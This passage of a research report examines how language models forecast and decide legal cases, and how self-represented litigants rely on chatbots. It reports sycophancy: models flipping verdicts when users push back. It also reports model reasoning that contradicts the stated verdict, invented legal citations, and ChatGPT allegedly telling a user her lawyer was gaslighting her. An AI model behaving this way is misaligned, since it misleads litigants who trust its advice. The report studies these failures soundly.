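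In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in wording could also lead models to very different conclusions, which a party with a stake in the answer could exploit. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 invented insurance disputes. They phrased each question in nine ways, for instance by ending it with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the person was *not* covered. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had read the same disputes. Fourteen of the models were open-weight and the other was GPT-4, so a current commercial model might do better.

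The choice of model can matter more than the wording. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Legal scholars have long disagreed about what someone should do in this situation, so neither model made a mistake. But a user who asked only one of them would not know that the other gives nearly the opposite advice.

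A chatbot's answer about the same case can also change from month to month as developers update their products. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes research by Chen, who sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 800,000 queries about interpreting legal texts and concluded that their responses were inconsistent over time.

### How far a better advocate moves the verdict

Suttle and Lillis, of Maynooth University and University College Dublin, set out to measure how strongly the quality of each side's argument affects a model's verdict. A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there is little point in hearing the parties, but should not always side with the more skilful advocate, because the verdict would then depend on the lawyers rather than on their clients' cases.

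The researchers used five cases each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of them appeals in which at least one judge dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason. Three of the advocate models also acted as judges, so they sometimes ruled on their own arguments. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time against any other if argument quality made no difference.

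Their measure of persuadability is the distance from that 50%. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, it is

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

If one advocate wins 72 of 100 trials and the other wins 28, persuadability is (72 − 28) ÷ 200 = 0.22, the gap between 72% and 50%.

Every model could be persuaded to some degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. It won more often when the gap in skill was wide, usually when GPT-5.1 argued against the older GPT-4o. The table shows the stronger advocate's win rate for the widest gap and the results of two follow-up tests.

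| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped order | Verdicts that changed after one opposing argument | The same, with the model's first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
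| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(Suttle and Lillis used Gemini 3.1 Pro for the follow-up tests because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.)

Each win rate comes from roughly 100 trials and could be off by about nine percentage points, so the small differences between the top three models mean little. DeepSeek's 90% is clearly higher. GPT-5 nano has the lowest figure, but apparently only because it was largely unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. It changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides.

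Suttle and Lillis argue that for almost all the models, swapping the order changes verdicts substantially more often than ordinary instability would. The evidence for Claude is convincing. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would produce disagreement in at most about 6% of repeated trials, but swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts. The evidence for Gemini is weaker. Swapping the order changed 11% of its verdicts, but it gave its usual answer only 92% of the time, which would produce disagreement in 8% to 15% of repeated trials. The changes may therefore have nothing to do with order.

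The experiment suggests that arguments persuaded the judge models partly by raising good legal points and partly by expressing them well. An advocate model given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Most judge models were also easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. Their training probably covered more American law, so they may have been better at recognising strong legal points in those cases. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it was consistently the least persuasive to the judge models, so the models were apparently responding partly to something that the graduates did not value.

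The results also allow a test of the models as forecasters, though Suttle and Lillis did not intend one. Acting as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 appeals, and that party was the real winner in six of them. GPT-5.1 favoured the real winner in five of 11 such cases, and Gemini in six of 12. The total is 17 of 36, about what coin tosses would give. The prompt asked how a court *should* decide, and the researchers had chosen cases that divided experienced judges, so the result can't be extended to routine claims.

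### When only one side has a good lawyer

Suppose 100 workers bring hard cases of this kind, and 50 would win if both sides had equally good advocates. If every employer has the stronger advocate, about 28 workers win when GPT-5.1 decides the cases, and about 10 win when DeepSeek does. The law and the facts are the same, so with GPT-5.1 about 22 more workers lose because the other side argued better.

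Human judges surely favour better advocates too, which is one reason people pay for them. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges in the same way, so we don't know whether the models are more easily swayed. In a hearing, though, a judge can ask a worker without a lawyer what she means and notice a point she has failed to make, while the models had only the two written arguments. How much influence an advocate should have is a political question, as Suttle and Lillis say, and the answer depends on how a society wants to treat people who argue badly.

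The same effect can distort a forecast. If the warehouse worker pastes her letter and the reply from her employer's solicitor into a chatbot, its estimate will partly reflect who writes better. The tribunal would also read both documents, but it would then hear witnesses.

More often the chatbot will have only her side. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by asking each model to decide a case without arguments and then giving it an argument for the opposite result. The three leading models changed their verdicts in 7% to 17% of trials, and the low end is no more than random variation would produce. DeepSeek changed its verdict in 76% of trials, and one version of Qwen, another Chinese open-weight model, did so in 93%. Leading models therefore give users some protection against one-sided argument, but cheaper ones may give almost none.

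That protection covers arguments but not facts. The experiment used the same neutral summary of the facts throughout, whereas the worker supplies the facts herself. If she leaves out the lighter job she turned down, even a model unaffected by rhetoric will decide the case on incomplete facts. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of this in their Chinese cases, where models tended to predict a win for whichever side had filed evidence.

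In another version of the test, the model saw its own first verdict, followed by a message from the user arguing for the opposite one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its verdict in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it saw the same argument without its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict slightly less often when it saw its earlier answer. Depending on which chatbot she uses, a worker who argues against a discouraging forecast may therefore get a more favorable one even though her chances have not improved.

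### Writing the judgment

Judges also have to explain their decisions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then write a judgment in a practice case in two hours. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik all scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Their judgments contained citations to the wrong legal provisions, invented material and weak arguments. When the researchers had language models mark the exam, the marks often differed from the official committee's, so having one model check another's judgment would not have been a reliable way to catch these errors.

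These are older models, and stronger ones might pass today. The choice-of-law experiment suggests that newer models apply rules more reliably, though it tested only one American problem and did not grade the quality of the writing. Posner finds that models now write polished, coherent opinions that are sometimes hard to tell from a human judge's, but he doubts that the reasons given in them led to the result. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, for example, a model occasionally reasoned towards one party and then named the other as the winner.

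## Criminal cases: predicting guilt, charges and sentences

A forecast of a criminal case can cover whether the court will convict, for which offence, and how long the sentence will be. Most research uses Chinese judgments and does not try to predict conviction, because Chinese courts convict almost everyone who reaches trial.

*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) presents the standard collection of judgments for a Chinese competition in AI and law. It contains 2,676,075 judgments, each with a single defendant, selected from 5.7 million criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public website. A program reads the facts of a case and has to name the charge (out of 202), the article of the criminal law that applies (out of 183) and the prison term. In one example, the correct answers for a defendant named Hu are intentional injury, Article 234 and 12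 months.

The facts come from the judgment itself. Chinese judgments follow a standard format, so software could extract the facts from one section and the answers from the section on the result. The task is therefore outcome identification, which risks leakage.

In the first tests, a neural network predicted the right charge in 97.6% of cases. But the ten most common charges account for 79% of the collection, and the network's recall, averaged over all charges, was only 21.4%. A simpler word-based classifier was less accurate, at 94.0%, but its average recall was 56.2%, so it was much better at recognising rare crimes. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the competition had a stricter second round, in which the organisers tested the programs on 35,922 newly collected judgments after the teams had finalised them.

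### Why convictions alone cannot teach innocence

*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that CAIL2018 and similar datasets contain only guilty verdicts. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions below 0.1% since 2010. The rate is low partly because prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial.

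A program trained on CAIL2018 can only predict a crime, so it will predict one even for a man who acted in self-defence. Adding acquittals in their real proportion would hardly help. At a rate of 0.1%, a dataset of this size would contain about 2,700 acquittals, or 13 per charge, which is below the 30-case minimum Xiao and colleagues set for including a charge.

Training for accuracy also gives a program little reason to learn from those few acquittals, because always answering "guilty" would be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose some detail is 100 times as common in acquittals as in convictions. When it appears, the chance of acquittal rises from 0.1% to about

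(0.001 × 100) ÷ (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) ≈ 9%

The most accurate answer is still "guilty", even though the detail is very strong evidence of innocence.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise innocence by having a language model rewrite real convictions as innocent cases. Annotators checked samples of the results. In an illegal logging case, for example, the offence required at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the rewrite reduced the amount to 3. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model whose training included judgment prediction, named the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases but recognised none of the innocent ones.

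The failure came largely from the training data. When the researchers trained Qwen2, a general-purpose model, on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants, its accuracy rose from 30% to 83%. It reached 87% when the model also had to check separately for a justification such as self-defence and for a lack of criminal responsibility. But these cases were invented, and the reasons for innocence may be easier to spot in them than in real cases.

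Lu and colleagues studied an earlier stage of real cases, using 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors. Models had to determine whether the prosecutor brought charges, found too little evidence, found no criminal liability, or waived punishment for a minor crime. Recent models did worse on this task, which has four possible answers, than at predicting charges in CAIL2018, which has about 200. Macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.78 to 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.68 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4. For cases with no criminal liability, their F1 scores were only 0.56, 0.35 and 0.30, respectively.

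Training a model on more dropped cases did not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on sets in which up to 55% of cases had ended for lack of evidence. The share of such cases it identified in the test rose from 24% to 91%, but the share of these labels that were correct fell from 64% to 8%. The model had mainly learned to give the label more often, though some of the fall was predictable because most test cases had led to charges, a higher share than in training.

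### Korean acquittals and a defence lawyer

In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested models on real acquittals from South Korea. "Guilty bias" is their term for a model's tendency to accept the prosecution's account as fact. They searched published trial judgments for phrases typical of acquittals, such as "lack of proof of crime" and "self-defense", and collected 2,121 cases. The court found no offence established in 1,464 of these, the conduct justified in 431, and the defendant not responsible in 226. A police investigator checked this sorting. The researchers then added 1,291 convictions.

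In the comparison method, a model lists who did what to whom and with what intent. It then decides whether the conduct meets the definition of a crime, whether anything justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. Jeong and Lee's method adds a defence lawyer, played by the same model. On each question, the model answers as a judge, writes the best defence it can from the facts, and decides again after considering that defence. An answer in the defendant's favour at any stage ends the case.

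| Model | Acquitted defendants called guilty | The same, with the lawyer | Convicted defendants called innocent | The same, with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 58% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 62% | – | – |

Without the lawyer, Qwen labelled 90% of convicted defendants and 84% of acquitted ones guilty, a gap of 6 percentage points. With the lawyer, the figures were 69% and 17%, a gap of 52 points. Llama labelled more of the acquitted defendants guilty with the lawyer than without, but its gap also grew, from 18 points to 35. The method therefore improved how well both models separated the two groups and did not just make them more lenient.

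The defence role may not account for all of the improvement, though. Jeong and Lee also tried an existing method in which copies of the model debate the case without fixed roles. With Qwen, this method predicted guilty verdicts for 95% of convicted defendants and 43% of acquitted ones, also a gap of 52 points. Compared with that debate, adding a defence lawyer mainly replaced wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee defend this by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible, while a court can correct a false acquittal.

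How good this trade-off is depends on how many defendants are innocent. If 30 out of 1,000 were innocent, Qwen, at its error rates with the lawyer, would acquit 25 of them and about 304 of the 970 guilty defendants. Only one acquittal in 13 would be correct. That might be useful to a defence organisation looking for cases to review, but it would be unacceptable as a set of verdicts.

Qwen still predicted guilt for 354 acquitted defendants and innocence for 404 convicted ones. Of the 404 false acquittals, 370 occurred at the first question, whether the conduct was a crime at all. In about two-thirds of those 370, it reasoned that the conduct met the definition but gave "no" as its final answer. Assault cases made up 42% of the false acquittals. In these, the model often accepted a claim of self-defence too readily when both sides had joined the fight.

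A version of Qwen trained on Zhang and colleagues' invented cases did very badly on the real Korean cases. It predicted guilt for only 9% of innocent defendants in a test of similar invented cases, but for 83% of acquitted Korean defendants. It predicted guilt for just 50% of convicted Korean defendants, so it predicted guilt more often when the real court had acquitted. Jeong and Lee blame artificial clues in the invented cases. The change from Chinese to Korean law and legal writing could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

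The term "guilty bias" may be somewhat misleading. Courts acquitted most of the defendants because the evidence was weak, but the descriptions of the facts largely follow the prosecution's account. If that account describes a man taking money from a till, and the court later finds the theft unproven, someone who reads only the account can't tell which part the court doubted. The prompts also instructed the models to judge only on the stated facts, for which "guilty" may be a reasonable answer.

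### Charges and prison terms

Models are better at telling one crime from another. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, trained Qwen3-8B to search statutes, judicial interpretations, sentencing guidelines and past cases before answering. They had found that models often fail because they search for the wrong thing. If a man borrows a phone and runs off with it, the charge depends on whether the owner meant to give the phone up. If not, the crime is theft. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses that question.

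The researchers compared the model's searches in successful and failed attempts at the same case and turned the differences into marking criteria. They then rewarded the model for searches that met the criteria as well as for correct answers, and revised the criteria as the model improved. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases. BERT, which is closely related to the H-BERT model from the Strasbourg tests, learned from labelled cases and did not search.

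| Model | Charge | Law article | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted without search | 56.9% | 60.9% | 8.7% |
| BERT | 76.4% | 80.6% | 19.2% |
| LegalEvolver | 79.4% | 82.1% | 22.1% |

LegalEvolver's macro-F1 was 0.72 for charges, 0.71 for articles of law and 0.21 for prison terms. On 2,000 cases with several defendants, it predicted the right charge in 84.4% and the right term in 25.6%. The researchers chose the test cases evenly across charges, so these figures can't be compared with the 97.6% from 2018, when most test cases involved common crimes. LegalEvolver led BERT by three points on charges, and with 1,000 cases the margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 points.

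Prison terms remain very hard to predict. LegalEvolver predicted the correct term in at most 28% of the cases where it predicted the correct charge. A sentence can depend on a confession, repayment or the habits of the local court, and two reasonable judges may choose different terms.

Contamination may have raised these scores, and the search may have too. LegalEvolver's database of past cases also comes from China Judgments Online, so unless the test cases were missing from it, a search could have returned the same case the model was predicting.

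Similar past cases can often predict the charge without a language model. Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested a simple word-matching search on 560 CAIL cases with 112 possible charges. The most common charge among the 17 most similar past cases was correct 58% of the time. They also simulated better search systems. Once the simulated search was good enough, copying the charge from the top result was more accurate than showing that result to ChatGPT and asking for an answer. Newer models probably make better use of the similar cases they are shown.

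### Differences between groups of defendants

These studies break down the models' errors by charge or type of outcome, not by the defendant's gender, religion or ethnicity. So they can't show whether the models predict harsher outcomes for some groups, or whether any such difference comes from the model or from the courts.

To tell whether a model reproduces the courts' gender disparity or adds to it, researchers would have to compare its predictions with real sentences. Suppose courts give men 12 months and women 10 for similar thefts. A model that predicts 12 and 10 reproduces the disparity, while one that predicts 13 and 9 adds to it. Changing only the defendant's gender in the case description would show whether the model responds to gender directly. A model that reproduces the disparity may predict sentences accurately, but a judge who used its predictions as a guide would help preserve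 that disparity.

The closest available evidence concerns American risk scores for reoffending. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a study of 27,357 drug sentences in Virginia, which concluded that a risk tool's recommendations reduced gender disparity, in women's favour, but caused racial bias in favour of White offenders. In another study it describes, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for White defendants than for Black ones. That disparity arose from how judges used the tool, so testing the tool alone would have missed it.

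### Similar-case tools in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have used software to compare cases since 2015. Ferrari and colleagues describe a group of systems called Same Type Case Reference, which vary by province. A judge uploads a complaint or hearing record and receives comparable judgments. The software can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft the judgment. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases, and the systems are partly meant to limit the discretion of ordinary judges.

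Officials say these tools make courts faster and more consistent. Independent evidence is more limited and less favourable. One of the best-known tools, Shanghai's System 206, helps judges check evidence in criminal cases. According to research that Ferrari and colleagues cite, its benefits have been uneven and courts use it mostly for simple, high-volume cases. Courts do not publish every judgment, so a search for similar cases may misrepresent past practice. It is unclear how many Chinese court decisions these tools influence.

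The strongest claim concerns FaXin, a large AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. Ferrari and colleagues write that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that its records are used in the judge's performance review. Their source is a forthcoming manuscript by two other scholars, not an official document or a count of alerts. The claim may be accurate, but it does not establish how often alerts occur or lead judges to change a decision.

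Such an alert could influence a judge without binding her. Suppose the software expects 8 to 16 months for a certain kind of theft, and she thinks 6 is right because the defendant was desperate and repaid the money. A 6-month sentence would lead to a review and a mark on her record. If she is busy or hopes for promotion, she may well choose 8 months to avoid both.

Her sentence then joins the past cases that the software compares with later ones. Suppose judges' own views of this crime average 12 months and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the software flags any sentence more than one standard deviation from the average, meaning below 8 months or above 16. If every judge outside that range moves to its nearest edge, the standard deviation of actual sentences falls to about 2.9 months. The range recalculated from those sentences alone is roughly 9 to 15 months,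 and it narrows further after another round. The judges then appear from the record to agree almost completely, although their opinions have not changed.

Some of this pressure could be good for defendants. Two people who commit the same theft should not get very different sentences because they had different judges, and an alert could expose a careless or corrupt decision. But the software would need to distinguish good reasons for departing from the average from bad ones, and current accuracy on prison terms gives little reason to think it could. A court that flagged every sentence that differed from LegalEvolver's prediction would have flagged 78% of the test cases.

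The pressure could be greatest when a judge wants to acquit. Where courts convict more than 999 of every 1,000 defendants, nearly every acquittal departs from the pattern of past cases, including acquittals that are plainly right.

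## People without lawyers who rely on a chatbot's forecast

A self-represented litigant, called "pro se" in American courts, conducts a court case without a lawyer. When a chatbot gives a doubtful forecast, a lawyer can compare it with the file and with earlier cases, but a self-represented litigant often has nothing to compare it with and may decide to sue, settle or give up because of the forecast.

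Most research on people without lawyers who use chatbots is about legal research and drafting court papers, and little of it is about forecasts. The best-known failure in these tasks is the invented citation, which anyone can detect by looking it up. A stated 70% chance of winning can't be checked that way, so evidence about drafting is weak evidence about forecasting.

### The rise in self-represented cases

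*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from the 2005 fiscal year onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022.

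Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer even before ChatGPT, such as civil rights and foreclosure disputes. The share hardly changed in types that usually need a lawyer, such as patent cases.

Shah and Levy drew a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to find out whether AI was writing court papers. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026, with a margin of error of about five points on the last figure. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives 18% as the share of self-represented filings, but the sample also included lawyers'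 complaints and probably overrepresented them. The share among self-represented people could well be higher.

Shah and Levy say they have not shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no group of courts without them to compare. Their evidence is that self-representation had long been stable, even through the 2008 recession, and that the rise was widespread. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest figure for any year up to 2022. That makes a local explanation unlikely, but a national one, such as lawyers becoming less affordable, could also have increased self-representation most in the kinds of cases people already brought alone. The growth of AI-written text is harder to explain that way. AI very probably contributed to the rise, but nobody knows how much.

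The win rate has not risen with the number of cases. The table shows the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome | Before capable chatbots | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

The 180-day limit makes the comparison between recent and older cases fair, since a case filed last year has had less time to finish. But it also means that the table covers few cases that went to trial. Within the 180 days, the results are slightly better than the win rate alone suggests. Settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 per quarter, and some of the people who settled presumably received money they would not otherwise have claimed. The figures do not include the amounts.

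A second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), analysed about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% to 16.9%. Using the text of complaints from the areas with the strongest growth, it estimated that AI wrote or helped write 13.9% of recent complaints that were not on standard forms. The complaints that appeared to involve AI cited more authorities and came disproportionately from first-time filers. Judges dismissed them more often, and they ended at earlier stages.

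The two findings are compatible. If 14% of complaints came from AI users and judges dismissed those complaints at a rate 10 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 1.4 points. The second finding also doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on.

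Neither study recorded what chatbots had told people about their chances. Shah and Levy mention that a chatbot might alert someone to a claim they didn't know they had, but they do not separate this effect from that of making complaints easier to draft. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of winning $50,000, so her claim is worth $5,000 on average, and she values the work of preparing it at $8,000. If a chatbot cuts that work to $3,000, filing is worthwhile. If the work still costs $8,000 but the chatbot convinces her that her chance is 25%, she thinks the claim is worth $12,500 and files at an average loss of $3,000. In both cases, court records would show only that she filed a complaint.

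### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

Self-represented cases also produce more paperwork than before. Shah and Levy counted an average of 23.3 entries in the court record during a case's first 180 days in mid-2025, up from 16.9 before chatbots. In one dispute, the company facing the filings has sued the chatbot's developer.

Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). The events described in its complaint are allegations, except where a court has ruled on them. Graciela Dela Torre, the woman at the centre of those events, is not a party to the lawsuit.

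Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life after it stopped paying her long-term disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors and omissions. He replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened.

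According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter had invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. She then fired her lawyers. Nippon Life alleges that after she told ChatGPT about the settlement and the dismissal, it proposed legal arguments for reopening the case and drafted the motion. The arguments were that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had not seen some of the terms when she signed.

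Dela Torre filed the motion on 22 January 2025. The judge denied it three weeks later, holding that the settlement was valid and that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in that case and alleges that she drafted them all with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that Nippon Life says does not exist under that citation. ChatGPT allegedly produced a summary of the case when the insurer asked about it.

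Nippon Life's lawsuit is about ChatGPT's advice, encouragement and drafting, including an invented citation. It does not allege that ChatGPT stated a chance of success, so it is not direct evidence of how people respond to a forecast. The clearest prediction came from the lawyer, who knew the file and said the case could not be reopened. The court soon proved him right. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's answer about his tone was enough to outweigh his correct forecast.

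The insurer claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practised law in Illinois without a licence. The insurer wants about $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the chatbot does not practise law because it isn't a person and has no "legal knowledge or skill" to apply, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT to help, and that it was up to her and the judge hearing her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also pointed out that users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon Life replied that a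 company is responsible for the tools it makes, and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking two conflicting positions, by praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while describing it as a program that merely predicts words. The positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a legal handbook can also be useful without having intentions. But ChatGPT, unlike a handbook, replied to a letter a user had received from her own lawyer, and that is the part of the story that most resembles a lawyer's work.

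The licensing claim also has weaknesses. Illinois has a separate law against corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on the older law written for individuals. In 1841 the state's supreme court said the older law was meant to protect litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", but here the company seeking protection is the litigant's opponent.

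The case was still pending in October 2026. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT forecast an outcome, but a ruling in its favor could still affect forecasts, because the Illinois decisions it cites count "all advice to clients" on legal matters as the practice of law. It would be hard to exclude telling someone that she has a 70% chance of winning from that definition. Lawmakers are also considering the question. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

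### Confidence in advice from a chatbot

In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people would act on a chatbot's legal advice. They used 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK, modelled on real posts to an online forum. For each question, GPT-4o and a lawyer who worked in that area of law both wrote an answer. Participants read nine answers of each kind and rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

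In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants did not know who had written each answer. They gave GPT-4o's advice an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, 7.08 to 6.82. In a third, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did better than chance.

The preference disappeared among participants who knew the source. They rated GPT-4o at 7.42 and the lawyers at 7.30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result is closer to ordinary life, because someone who types a question into ChatGPT knows that a chatbot is answering. The worrying finding is therefore that people were about as confident in the chatbot's advice as in a lawyer's, even when they knew which was which.

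The ratings measured confidence, not whether the advice was sound. In one question, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber, and GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission and that those rules do not restrict its material, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed GPT-4o might have given up a fence that the law allowed. Participants saw only one answer to each question, so they could not compare GPT-4o's advice with the lawyer's.

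This experiment tested advice rather than forecasts, and nobody had to act on it. The lawyers worked unpaid and kept their answers short, and they might take more trouble for a client. A stated probability could affect people differently from a paragraph of advice. It might make them more cautious by showing the uncertainty, or less cautious because a number seems like the result of a calculation. Nobody seems to have tested which happens when an ordinary person gets a chatbot's forecast of a real case.

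Some people already want legal advice from language models. Schneiders and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of people said they would probably use one for legal questions in future.

### What a wrong forecast costs in a settlement

Suppose a worker has a claim that would bring her $50,000 if she won, going to trial would cost her $10,000 whatever the result, and her former employer offers $20,000 to settle. A chatbot puts her chance of winning at 70%. Trial then looks worth

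0.70 × $50,000 − $10,000 = $25,000

so she refuses the offer. If her true chance is 50%, trial is worth

0.50 × $50,000 − $10,000 = $15,000

and refusing costs her $5,000 on average. The average hides how the loss would feel. Half the time she wins and ends up $40,000 ahead, and half the time she is $10,000 out of pocket when she could have had $20,000.

The offer and the cost of trial determine how good her chance has to be. She should refuse only if

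chance > ($20,000 + $10,000) ÷ $50,000 = 60%

A forecast is useful to her if it can reliably place her chances above or below 60%. A bare "70%" would settle her decision, even when the honest answer is "somewhere between 50% and 70%", which would leave it open. Language models can also give different answers to the same legal question, so she might refuse the offer on Monday and accept it on Tuesday though nothing in her case has changed.

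Going to court without a lawyer would reduce her costs, but it would probably reduce her chance of winning as well. If her costs fell to $1,000, a 42% chance of winning would be enough to justify refusing the offer. But if her chance fell from 50% with a lawyer to 30% without one, trial would be worth only $14,000. A chatbot that has learned mainly from cases fought by lawyers might give her the 50% figure, and nothing in her description of the dispute would correct it.

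The opposite mistake can be more expensive. Suppose her true chance is 70%, but the chatbot says 15% before she has filed anything. Trial then appears to lose her money:

0.15 × $50,000 − $10,000 = −$2,500

She drops a claim that was worth $25,000, five times the average loss from wrongly refusing the settlement. A judge eventually corrects an over-optimistic plaintiff, at some cost to everyone, but a person who never files does not appear in court records. Research based on filings, including Shah and Levy's, can therefore identify people whom chatbots may have encouraged too much, but not those whom chatbots discouraged from filing.

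### Evidence on real settlements

The best evidence on how forecasts change settlements is still the Mexico City experiment by Sadka and colleagues, though its forecasts came from a statistical model, not a chatbot. When the worker attended, the forecasts made settlement more likely and shortened the average case. The researchers built the forecasts from 5,000 past cases, according to a summary on VoxDev, a development economics site. Plaintiffs in that court recovered only about 20% of what they claimed, and many had expected far more, so an accurate forecast usually lowered their hopes.

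*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (Niblett, 2025), the abstract of a talk in Hong Kong, describes empirical work on how settlements change when the parties can see an algorithm's prediction as they negotiate. Niblett expects lower costs, better judgment of risk and more settlements, but the abstract gives no results. He co-founded Blue J, a company that sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals.

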